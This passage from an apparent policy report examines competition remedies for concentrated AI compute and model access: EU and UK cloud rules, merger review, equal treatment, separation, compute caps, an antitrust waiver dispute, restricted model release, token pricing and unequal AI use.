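If getting the chips early makes Alder worth $500 million more, Cumulus's 20% stake gains $100 million. That exceeds its loss even if Birch takes away business worth $60 million in profit. With a 10% stake, Cumulus would gain only $50 million and lose money overall. Cumulus loses less by favouring Alder during a shortage, because other customers will quickly rent whatever Birch gives up.

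### The right to leave

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers the right to move to another provider or to their own machines. The provider must help with the move and keep the service running during it, as Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI* sets out. The customer gives up to two months' notice, after which the transfer normally takes 30 days, or up to seven months in exceptional cases, according to Deloitte Legal. From January 2027, providers can no longer charge for switching.

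Birch could therefore leave Cumulus by April if another cloud company had 40,000 chips available, but the Data Act doesn't require any company to supply them.

The end of switching charges will also save an AI developer little. At four bytes each, the 10 trillion tokens used to train the Korean model A.X K1 would fill 40 terabytes, which would cost $2,000 to move at five cents a gigabyte. Hospitals and banks with decades of records have much more to gain. Birch would pay more to break its contract than to move its data, since the Data Act allows "proportionate early termination penalties". If it had two years left on a contract worth $200 million a year, a penalty of 25% of the remaining value would come to $100 million.

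EU legislators have been negotiating changes to these rules since November 2025. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) calls cloud switching one of the two most important issues for business. The European Commission's proposal would exempt many older contracts for custom-made services, along with some small and medium-sized providers. Taylor Wessing points out that rented infrastructure would stay covered, so Birch would keep its right to leave. According to Greenberg Traurig, a compromise text from the member states would state more clearly that providers can charge termination penalties on fixed-term contracts.

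### Duties for the largest cloud companies

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", companies that businesses depend on to reach their customers. A company normally qualifies if it has at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of at least €75 billion, and a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. Cloud companies had avoided gatekeeper status because they sell mainly to businesses, which makes individual users hard to count (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*). But the Commission can also designate a company after investigating its size, its hold on customers and how long its position has lasted.

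The European Commission opened investigations into Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure in November 2025, and on 8 December 2026 it announced that it had designated both as gatekeepers (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). It found that proprietary technical features make it hard for customers to switch and that heavy investment in AI services reinforces customers' dependence, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026). Both companies have until June 2027 to comply. Amazon says it will go to court, Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*, but the duties will apply during a challenge unless a judge suspends them.

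Amazon and Microsoft will have to let customers move their data continuously and in real time, and may not restrict customers from switching between software services they reach through the companies' clouds. They also can't use business customers' private data to compete with those customers. If Cumulus were a gatekeeper, it couldn't use Birch's computing bills to work out when Birch would release its next model and time its own release accordingly.

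The DMA would do little about the 60,000 chips, however, because it requires fair and non-discriminatory access to app stores, search engines and social networks, but not to clouds. A third investigation, into whether the DMA's duties suit cloud computing, is still open. The DMA allows 18 months for such an inquiry, so the report should appear around May 2027, and the Commission could then propose new duties. Even with a suitable rule, Birch would have to wait, since the first two fines under the DMA, €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta, came 13 months after the Commission opened the cases. The maximum fine is 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

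The designations also leave out Google, the world's largest owner of AI compute. Microsoft has complained about the omission, and Open Markets Institute Europe's *OMI Applauds EU Decision To Appoint Amazon and Microsoft As Cloud Gatekeepers* (2026) calls for an investigation of Google too. Google has 14% of the worldwide general cloud market, compared with 28% for Amazon and 21% for Microsoft, which shows that ordinary cloud revenue is a poor measure of control over AI chips.

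Britain has similar powers but has used them more cautiously. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give "strategic market status" to a company that has substantial, entrenched market power in a digital activity and a position of strategic significance. The CMA can then write rules for that company, including a ban on discriminatory terms. British law could therefore help Birch more directly than the DMA.

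The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began investigating the cloud market in October 2023. Its final decision, *Cloud services market investigation* (July 2025), recommended considering strategic market status for Amazon and Microsoft, each of which had up to 40% of British cloud spending. In March 2026 the CMA's board decided to rely instead on voluntary steps, set out in *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). The two companies agreed to give British customers at least 180 days to switch providers without data-transfer fees, and to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

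Defenders of this approach say voluntary changes arrive sooner. In *Cloud giants are found to be harming UK competition*, campaigners at the Balanced Economy Project had expected the formal route to take another 12 to 18 months. But Kirkwood (2026) reports in *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* that the campaigners also argue voluntary commitments tend to be "overly general and difficult to enforce". The CMA's chair, who used to work for Amazon, took no part in the decision.

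The companies' offers weren't enough on one point. The CMA had found that Microsoft charges Amazon and Google much more for some of its business software than it charges customers of its own cloud. As in the Cumulus case, the owner of something that rivals need supplies it on better terms to its own side. The CMA therefore opened a case on Microsoft's business software in May 2026. In October it proposed to designate the company, and it must decide by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). Designation could make Microsoft's software cheaper on other clouds but wouldn't cover chips.

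### Mergers, and investments that resemble them

An authority could also have examined Cumulus's stake when Cumulus bought the shares. In the United States, the Clayton Act forbids a company to buy all or part of another if the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", and even a minority stake can break this law. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that the chemical company du Pont had done so by buying 23% of General Motors, because the stake gave it an advantage in selling paint and fabrics to the carmaker. The government had sued in 1949, about 30 years after du Pont bought the shares.

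European law is harder to apply to such stakes. The EU generally reviews a deal only if the buyer gains control. Britain also reviews deals that give the buyer "material influence", but the CMA still found that it couldn't examine Google's investment in Anthropic. It took almost 15 months to decide, in March 2025, that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI didn't count as a merger. The CMA did treat Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, another AI developer, as a merger, but cleared it.

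An authority that reviewed Cumulus's investment in time could approve it on condition that Cumulus treated Alder and other developers equally. Authorities can impose such conditions on chip companies as well as cloud providers. When Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020, China's market regulator made it promise to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair and non-discriminatory terms. American export controls later stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips in China. In September 2025 the regulator preliminarily found that Nvidia had broken the country's competition law.

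Merger review could become more important in a bust, since Wheeler expects dominant companies to buy struggling rivals. A buyer can argue that the rival would have closed anyway. That argument is strongest when the rival's equipment would otherwise leave the market, but someone else would probably buy a bankrupt cloud company's data centres, perhaps at a lower price.

### Coal wagons and computer chips

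A duty of equal treatment would deal with Birch's complaint most directly. American railways once favoured some customers much as Cumulus favours Alder, and the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 banned "undue or unreasonable preference". Telephone companies later came under a similar rule. Both were common carriers, which had to serve anyone willing to pay reasonable charges.

Allocating scarce coal wagons raised nearly the same problem as allocating scarce AI chips. When wagons ran short, railways divided them among mines according to each mine's capacity, but some railways didn't count the wagons that carried coal for their own engines. A mine that sold fuel to the railway could therefore get more than its share. Federal regulators ordered the Illinois Central to count those wagons, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in 1910.

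If Cumulus had to divide its chips in proportion to orders, Birch would get

60,000 × 40,000 ÷ 100,000 = 24,000 chips

and Alder 36,000. But Birch could increase its share to 36,000 by ordering 90,000 chips. A regulator would need a harder measure to manipulate, such as past use or paid deposits, though past use favours established developers. It would also have to decide whether to count chips that a cloud company uses for its own models, which is the modern version of the railway's fuel wagons. At Google these make up a large part of the total.

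Regulators would also have to allow some differences in treatment. For instance, Anthropic could reasonably expect early access to the Trainium chips it helps Amazon develop.

No general duty of this kind covers cloud computing in the United States or the EU. In January 2025 an American appeals court ruled that the communications regulator couldn't treat internet providers as common carriers, so a duty for clouds would almost certainly need a new law. EU competition law already forbids a dominant company from disadvantaging some customers by giving them worse terms for equivalent deals. But Birch would first have to prove that Cumulus was dominant, which would be difficult if Cumulus had only 28% of the market.

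Birch might also wait many years. The EU's case against Google for favouring its own shopping service began in 2010 and ended in the courts in 2024. The Commission can issue temporary orders in urgent cases, but it rarely does. In 2019 it took less than four months to issue one against the chipmaker Broadcom.

### Separating clouds from models

A rule of equal treatment needs constant supervision, because Cumulus would still profit from breaking it. Separation would remove that motive by requiring Cumulus to sell its stake in Alder and any model business of its own.

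American railways show how easily owners can get round such a rule. In 1906 Congress banned them from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, so that they couldn't favour their own coal. In 1909 the Supreme Court ruled that a railway could still carry coal from a company in which it owned shares. A modern law that made Amazon and Google spin off their model teams but let them keep their shares in Anthropic would have the same loophole.

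Separation usually takes years. The US government sued the telephone company AT&T in 1974 to break it up, and its local telephone companies became independent in 1984. In the EU, the Commission can order a gatekeeper to sell a business only after repeated breaches of the Digital Markets Act (DMA).

After winning a monopoly case over Google's search engine, the US Department of Justice sought a partial separation in AI. In November 2024 it asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that it would lose an important investor, and the department withdrew the request in March 2025, citing a risk of "unintended consequences". Anthropic's objection applies to separation more generally, because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on cloud companies' money.

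A limit on the size of stakes would be less drastic. In the Cumulus example, Cumulus would no longer profit from favouring Alder if its stake fell below 12%, since 12% of $500 million is $60 million. But a regulator wouldn't know these figures in advance, and Cumulus might favour Alder anyway if Alder were its biggest customer.

### A ceiling on compute

Some governments have limited how much radio spectrum one mobile operator can hold. In 1994 the American communications regulator set the limit at 45 megahertz out of roughly 180 in most areas, so that each market could support at least four operators. It raised the limit in 2001 and abolished it in 2003. Britain set a limit of 37% for its 2021 auction.

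If no company could own more than 15% of the world's AI compute, Google would have to give up 2 million H100 equivalents and Microsoft 500,000, based on figures from the end of 2025. Together, that is more than OpenAI was using at the time.

Spectrum is easier to cap because a government issues the licences and the total is fixed. If one operator can't buy a frequency, another can. The same is roughly true of chips during a shortage, when TSMC can sell whatever Google doesn't take. But in a glut, a cap could lead companies to build fewer chips in total.

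A cap could apply to the chips a company owns or to the chips it uses. A cap on ownership wouldn't affect OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent their chips, while a cap on use would require regulators to track rentals that change hands within months. An ownership cap would help Birch only if Cumulus had to sell chips and the buyer rented them to Birch.

No government appears to have capped companies' shares of the world's AI compute. Even the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have limited where companies put their chips, but not how many they owned in total.

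| Measure | Who can act | How long it takes | Status in December 2026 | Layer it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to switch | EU customers and national authorities | Three to nine months | In force | Cloud |
| Duties for designated companies | European Commission, CMA | About a year to designate; another year to punish a breach | Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds designated in the EU; no British cloud designation | Cloud and software |
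| Merger review | Competition authorities | Weeks to about a year | In force, but many minority stakes escape it in Europe | Any layer where one company buys into another |
| Equal treatment | Legislators, then a regulator | Years to pass a law; perhaps weeks per dispute afterwards | No general duty for clouds | Cloud and its chips |
| Separation | Courts or legislators | Up to a decade | Not in use for AI | Link between clouds and models |
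| Compute cap | Legislators | Years | Not adopted | Ownership or use of chips |

### Size, speed and national champions

Large companies have advantages that a regulator could destroy. Marciniak accepts that combining clouds, models and software can lower costs and produce a more coherent service. A right to switch or a rule of equal treatment leaves most of these benefits in place, since neither limits Cumulus's size. Separation and caps are a greater threat to these benefits because they could prevent a company from designing its chips and models together, as Google does.

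Slowness is a more serious problem for the milder measures. The British cloud investigation began 40 months before the deadline for the Microsoft decision. If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, a new chip after 40 months does 2.4 times as much work per dollar. Birch needs its chips in 2027, and winning a case in 2030 wouldn't bring back the customers it had lost. Such delays are a good reason to set duties in advance, as the DMA does, and to make more use of temporary orders. A slow case can still be useful if it deters other companies, or if it removes an obstacle that lasts longer than a chip, such as Microsoft's software prices.

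Opponents of strict rules in the United States can also argue that limits on American companies would help China. But Chinese companies own far less compute than American ones, and export controls restrict what they can buy. Chips that Google had to give up under a cap would mostly go to other American companies or their allies. The argument would be stronger if a cap discouraged investment altogether.

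In Europe the national interest is the opposite, because both designated companies are American, and European providers had only 15% of the region's cloud market in 2024. A Microsoft outage from 12 to 14 November 2026 disrupted hospitals, schools and police forces around the world, giving governments another reason to want alternatives. The CMA says decisions about technological sovereignty belong to the government, though it expects that more competition will help. Marciniak thinks competition enforcement is necessary but not enough, and also wants public research capacity and ways for people to appeal against companies' decisions.

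### The antitrust waiver dispute

Competition law can also hinder rivals that have a good reason to cooperate. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Judges are especially hostile to agreements that restrict output, and a promise by leading developers to delay their next models could look very much like one.

In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought the companies could start talking without one. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued both companies, along with Google and SpaceXAI, on 18 September. The subscribers alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down AI amounted to an illegal agreement.

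The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed on something, since rivals can hold the same opinion independently. American law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation. But even a weak case can make lawyers cautious, because successful plaintiffs receive three times their losses. If 50 million subscribers had each overpaid by $1 a month for a year, the companies would owe them $1.8 billion.

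Good intentions are a poor defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's claim that competitive bidding would make buildings less safe. In 1969 the US government accused the big carmakers of using a joint project on pollution controls to delay the introduction of those controls. A broad waiver from antitrust law could let AI developers do something similar, or agree on safety standards that only they could afford to meet.

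Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Guidance is probably enough for companies to exchange warnings about dangerous capabilities or new ways around safeguards, since they can do that without discussing prices or release dates. The Department of Justice can already review a proposed collaboration and say whether it intends to challenge it, though that doesn't stop private lawsuits. Congress gave companies firmer protection in 2015 for sharing information about cyber threats, and it could do the same for AI incidents.

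A joint pause is different because it would directly reduce what customers could buy. If one is necessary, a law that binds every developer would be safer than a private agreement among four of them, and would also cover companies that had refused to join.

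## Prices, quotas and restricted release of the strongest models

Competing developers can still restrict who gets their best models. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic limited their strongest cybersecurity models to organisations they had approved, and their strongest general models to paying customers. People on ChatGPT's free plan got a small model called Luna. Companies usually pay by the token, and their bills can rise even as the price per token falls.

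### From a finished model to a user

At first, only the developer can run a new model, which it uses internally. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026) reported in November that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their newest models. The article is a second-hand account of staff opinion and does not report a company decision. Holding a model back protects the public from misuse, but it may widen the developer's lead because the developer can still use the model for coding and research.

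Selected partners often get access next. In June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol for about 20 partners that the US government had approved (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). An executive order had asked developers to voluntarily submit new models for review. Ordinary subscribers had Sol by early August, at most six weeks after the partners. In September, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra first to customers of Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme (Constellation Research, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). Pro subscribers had it before the end of the month.

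Other models remain restricted. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to security teams and life scientists who pass its checks. OpenAI's Daybreak has two levels of access. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, which makes some ordinary models refuse fewer security requests, but they need a paid plan, a physical security key and an identity check. Only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, which includes specialised models. The strongest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval. OpenAI warns that a contract or purchase does not guarantee access.

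| Gate | Example from 2026 | Who gets in | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Unreleased models | The developer's staff | The developer |
| Selected partners | GPT-5.6 Sol in June | About 20 organisations | OpenAI and the US government |
| Vetted professions | Mythos 5.2, GPT-6 Cyber | Approved security teams; life scientists for Mythos | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Paid plans | Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | Paying customers | The developer, through its prices |
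| Usage limits | GPT-6 Pro | Paying customers, up to a quota | OpenAI |
| Country lists | ChatGPT | Users in supported countries | OpenAI, within American law |

Google restricted access less tightly for Gemini 4 Argon, which it described as its most capable model for complex coding, mathematics and science. According to Google, the model was generally available to developers through the API from 13 October.

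Both law and company policy determine which countries get access. OpenAI has never supported ChatGPT in China, and in 2024 it began blocking API traffic from there. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they operate. Rich countries can be excluded too. When OpenAI launched "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, it left out Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

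### Who gets the dangerous models first

In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Restricted release gives defenders a head start with such a model. One reason OpenAI gives for its programme in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) is to find and repair flaws faster. People outside the programme can also benefit. For example, if Cisco uses the model to repair its routers, a clinic with no access to the model is safer once it installs the update.

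But the clinic may also run an appointment system that a local contractor wrote ten years ago, and no large company will repair that. Members of Daybreak can't pass their access on to customers, so the contractor would have to apply for its own. The members OpenAI named in April for its cyber defence programme included Bank of America, BlackRock, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Nvidia and Oracle, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. Anthropic has extended Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders, to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, so most countries probably have none.

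It seems right to keep GPT-6 Cyber away from anonymous users, but who should vet users is a separate question. A public body could set the criteria, reserve places for hospitals and small suppliers, and hear appeals, though each extra member admitted would add some risk of a leak.

The security argument is weaker for some other restrictions, such as OpenAI's approval requirement for a version of Astra configured for legal work. A large law firm can presumably manage the paperwork more easily than a tenant representing himself.

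### Why cheaper tokens can mean bigger bills

Developers bill companies for tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. OpenAI charges different rates for new input, for "cached" input that the model has recently processed, and for output:

cost = (new input × input price + cached input × cached price + output × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

with each price in dollars per million tokens. For GPT-6.2 Astra the three prices are $8, $0.40 and $40. For GPT-6 Luna they are $0.10, $0.01 and $0.50. A model that reasons for longer costs the same per token but writes more of them.

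Prices have fallen quickly. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic charged $25 for input and $125 for output when it previewed Mythos in April. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 and $40 for a model of the same class. Between 1 August and early September, the effective price businesses paid fell 38% for OpenAI and 22% for Anthropic, according to figures from the payments company Ramp in Fortune (2026).

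Agents can more than cancel out these savings. Suppose a property company wants to evict a tenant. Its lawyer gives a model the lease and letters, 30,000 tokens in all, and gets a 3,000-token answer. The company could instead have an agent prepare the whole case in 100 steps. The agent reads 100,000 tokens of documents and law, writes 100,000 tokens of notes and drafts, and at each step goes back over an average of 100,000 tokens it has already processed. That makes 10 million cached tokens. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the agent costs

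(100,000 × $8 + 10,000,000 × $0.40 + 100,000 × $40) ÷ 1,000,000 = $8.80

| Task | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra, September | GPT-6.2 Astra, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | $0.0045 | $0.45 | $0.36 |
| Agent with 100 steps | $0.16 | $16.00 | $8.80 |

If the company asked one question in September and used an agent in November, its bill rose almost twentyfold, even though the price of every kind of token had fallen by at least a fifth. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents. A thousand agents, each doing as much work as the one in November, would cost $8,800.

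Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months and then reportedly capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month, according to Fortune (2026). One employee's monthly limit would still cover 170 of these eviction cases.

Developers reply that customers should look at the cost of a finished task. OpenAI says it trained Astra to use fewer tokens and retries, and Anthropic made a similar argument when Fable 5 went on sale at twice the price of its Opus models. A model at twice the price saves money only if it uses less than half as many tokens. That may well happen on hard problems, where a weaker model keeps failing, but is less likely for a short letter.

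### One eviction, three budgets

If the student in Lucknow is the tenant, her free plan lets her ask Luna as many text questions as she likes. Each question would cost less than half a cent at business prices, which helps explain how OpenAI can afford this. The "Think" button for harder questions also uses Luna. Paying for ChatGPT Go wouldn't get her Sol or Astra either, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

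The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users* objected in August that free users no longer got any of OpenAI's frontier reasoning models. OpenAI replied that Luna, the model free users now get, was better than the one it replaced. Both points are correct. A student on the free plan gets better help than she did a year ago, but if her landlord pays for a subscription, his help may have improved even more.

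A neighbour with the $20 Plus plan can give the case to Astra. Three such cases would cost $26.40 at business prices, more than the monthly fee, so OpenAI has to limit use. In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, the journalist O'Malley (2026) reports that ChatGPT on this plan stopped answering him for hours or even days. The next plan up cost $100 a month and allowed five times the use.

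Small companies also have quotas. A standard seat on OpenAI's business plan includes 15 messages a month to GPT-6 Pro, and between 5 and 45 Astra messages every five hours in OpenAI's work and coding tools, according to *ChatGPT Business models and limits*. A company can buy credits when its quota runs out. A developer can effectively raise a model's price without changing the subscription fee by counting each use more heavily against the quota. In June Anthropic counted use of Fable 5 double against subscribers' limits, The Decoder reported.

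The property company on a token contract can have as many cases prepared as its budget allows, and it can pay double for faster answers. Heavy users may also get better value. Google charges $99.99 a month for five times as much use as its Pro plan allows and $199.99 for 20 times as much, so the more expensive plan gives twice as much use per dollar.

### Who uses AI, and how much

The best public figures on unequal use come mainly from the companies that sell AI. Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 sampled a million conversations with Claude and compared each country's share of them with its share of working-age people. Israel's share of conversations was seven times its share of working-age people and the United States' was 3.6 times, but India's was only about a quarter and Nigeria's a fifth. A 1% higher income per person went with 0.7% more use, so a country ten times as rich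 would use Claude about five times as much per person (10^0.7). The sample covers only one company's product, which is particularly popular with programmers.

Microsoft estimates that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North used an AI product in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the Global South. The gap had grown from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points in six months. The estimates are based on anonymised data from Microsoft's own software, adjusted for each country's devices and internet access.

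Use also differs within countries. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,123 American adults in early 2025 and found that about half of college graduates had used ChatGPT, compared with 18% of people who had not gone beyond high school. Education is only a rough guide to income, and curiosity or type of job could explain part of the gap.

These figures predate OpenAI's unlimited free chats, so the gap in who uses AI at all may have narrowed since. Sharp and colleagues note that ChatGPT has grown rapidly in low- and middle-income countries, helped by an interface that needs no technical skill. But Microsoft and Pew would count the student and an Uber employee as one user each, however much each uses AI. Wheeler warns in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* that falling prices alone won't close the gap in access. Halving the price of a token would let the student ask twice as many questions,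 but it would also let her landlord run twice as many agents.

### Giving people tokens

In *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, the legal scholar Frazier (2026) proposes that the US government give every American a monthly token allowance. The Treasury would buy tokens in bulk, and people could spend them on any certified model. The money could come from a levy on the largest developers or from the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone and internet connections.

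An allowance of $10 a month, enough for one eviction case with Astra, would cost

340 million people × $10 × 12 = $41 billion a year

before any bulk discount. That is more than half of Anthropic's annualised revenue in August. The Universal Service Fund spends about $8 billion a year, and even all of it would provide only $2 a month each. That would buy five questions to Astra or more than 400 to Luna, which people can already use for nothing. Recipients would gain use rather than control, though the freedom to take their tokens to a competitor would give developers some reason to listen to them.

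In 2024 Altman suggested "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get a share of a future model's computing power to use, sell or give away. If OpenAI had divided all its compute at the end of 2025 among 8 billion people, each would have had 19 seconds a day on an H100, and the company would have had nothing left for research or paying customers. If it had divided the compute among Americans alone, each would have had about seven minutes a day. A share that people can sell is more like property than a free subscription is, but its owner would still have no vote on how OpenAI trains the model. Frazier objects to giving a single private company so much influence. He also criticises Mark Zuckerberg's proposal to allocate advanced AI by auction. A landlord could outbid a student in an auction unless everyone started with the same budget.

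Free access for particular groups costs much less. American landlords filed about 3.6 million eviction cases in 2018. Using Astra to prepare each tenant's case would cost about $32 million, less than a thousandth of the cost of the universal allowance. Frazier cites a Stanford study in which law professors preferred AI answers to other professors' answers 75% of the time. A good answer to a legal question doesn't necessarily win a case, so a court could start with a pilot in a few cities and compare the results. Public funding could keep the help available after a company's promotion ends.

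Schools and universities mostly rely on such promotions. Google offers college students a free year of its Pro plan. OpenAI offers approved life-science laboratories up to 30 free seats for up to 12 months, but only at American universities. The companies pay for these offers and can choose not to renew them, as OpenAI did with its free year in India.

### Rights to test and to buy

Outside researchers need protection as well as free tokens, because a developer can close their accounts if their tests look like an attack. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour", under which companies would promise not to suspend or sue people who test models in good faith. This would be a small burden on developers, but someone would have to distinguish researchers from attackers posing as researchers.

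Since October 2025, European law on social media has let researchers apply to a national regulator for access to the largest platforms' internal data. The regulator, not the platform, decides who qualifies. A similar rule for frontier models could require developers to give approved researchers a fixed quota of free use. Researchers wouldn't control the model, but they could publish the flaws they found, and regulators or customers could then demand changes.

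A duty to serve would help ordinary customers. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, argue that developers of the main models should not be able to hold back competitors through unfair differences in price, speed or quality. Suppose a start-up sells tenants a legal assistant that runs on OpenAI's Astra, and OpenAI then launches its own. Under this rule, OpenAI couldn't slow down the start-up's answers to win its customers. However, it could still charge everyone a price that few tenants could afford.

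A duty to serve all lawful customers would go further, since a developer would need a good reason to refuse anyone. During a shortage, other customers would have to wait longer or pay more as a result. The law would also have to allow refusals on security grounds, or any lawful customer could demand GPT-6 Cyber. The duty would not have helped foreign users of Fable in June, because Anthropic cut them off on the orders of the same government that would have had to enforce it.
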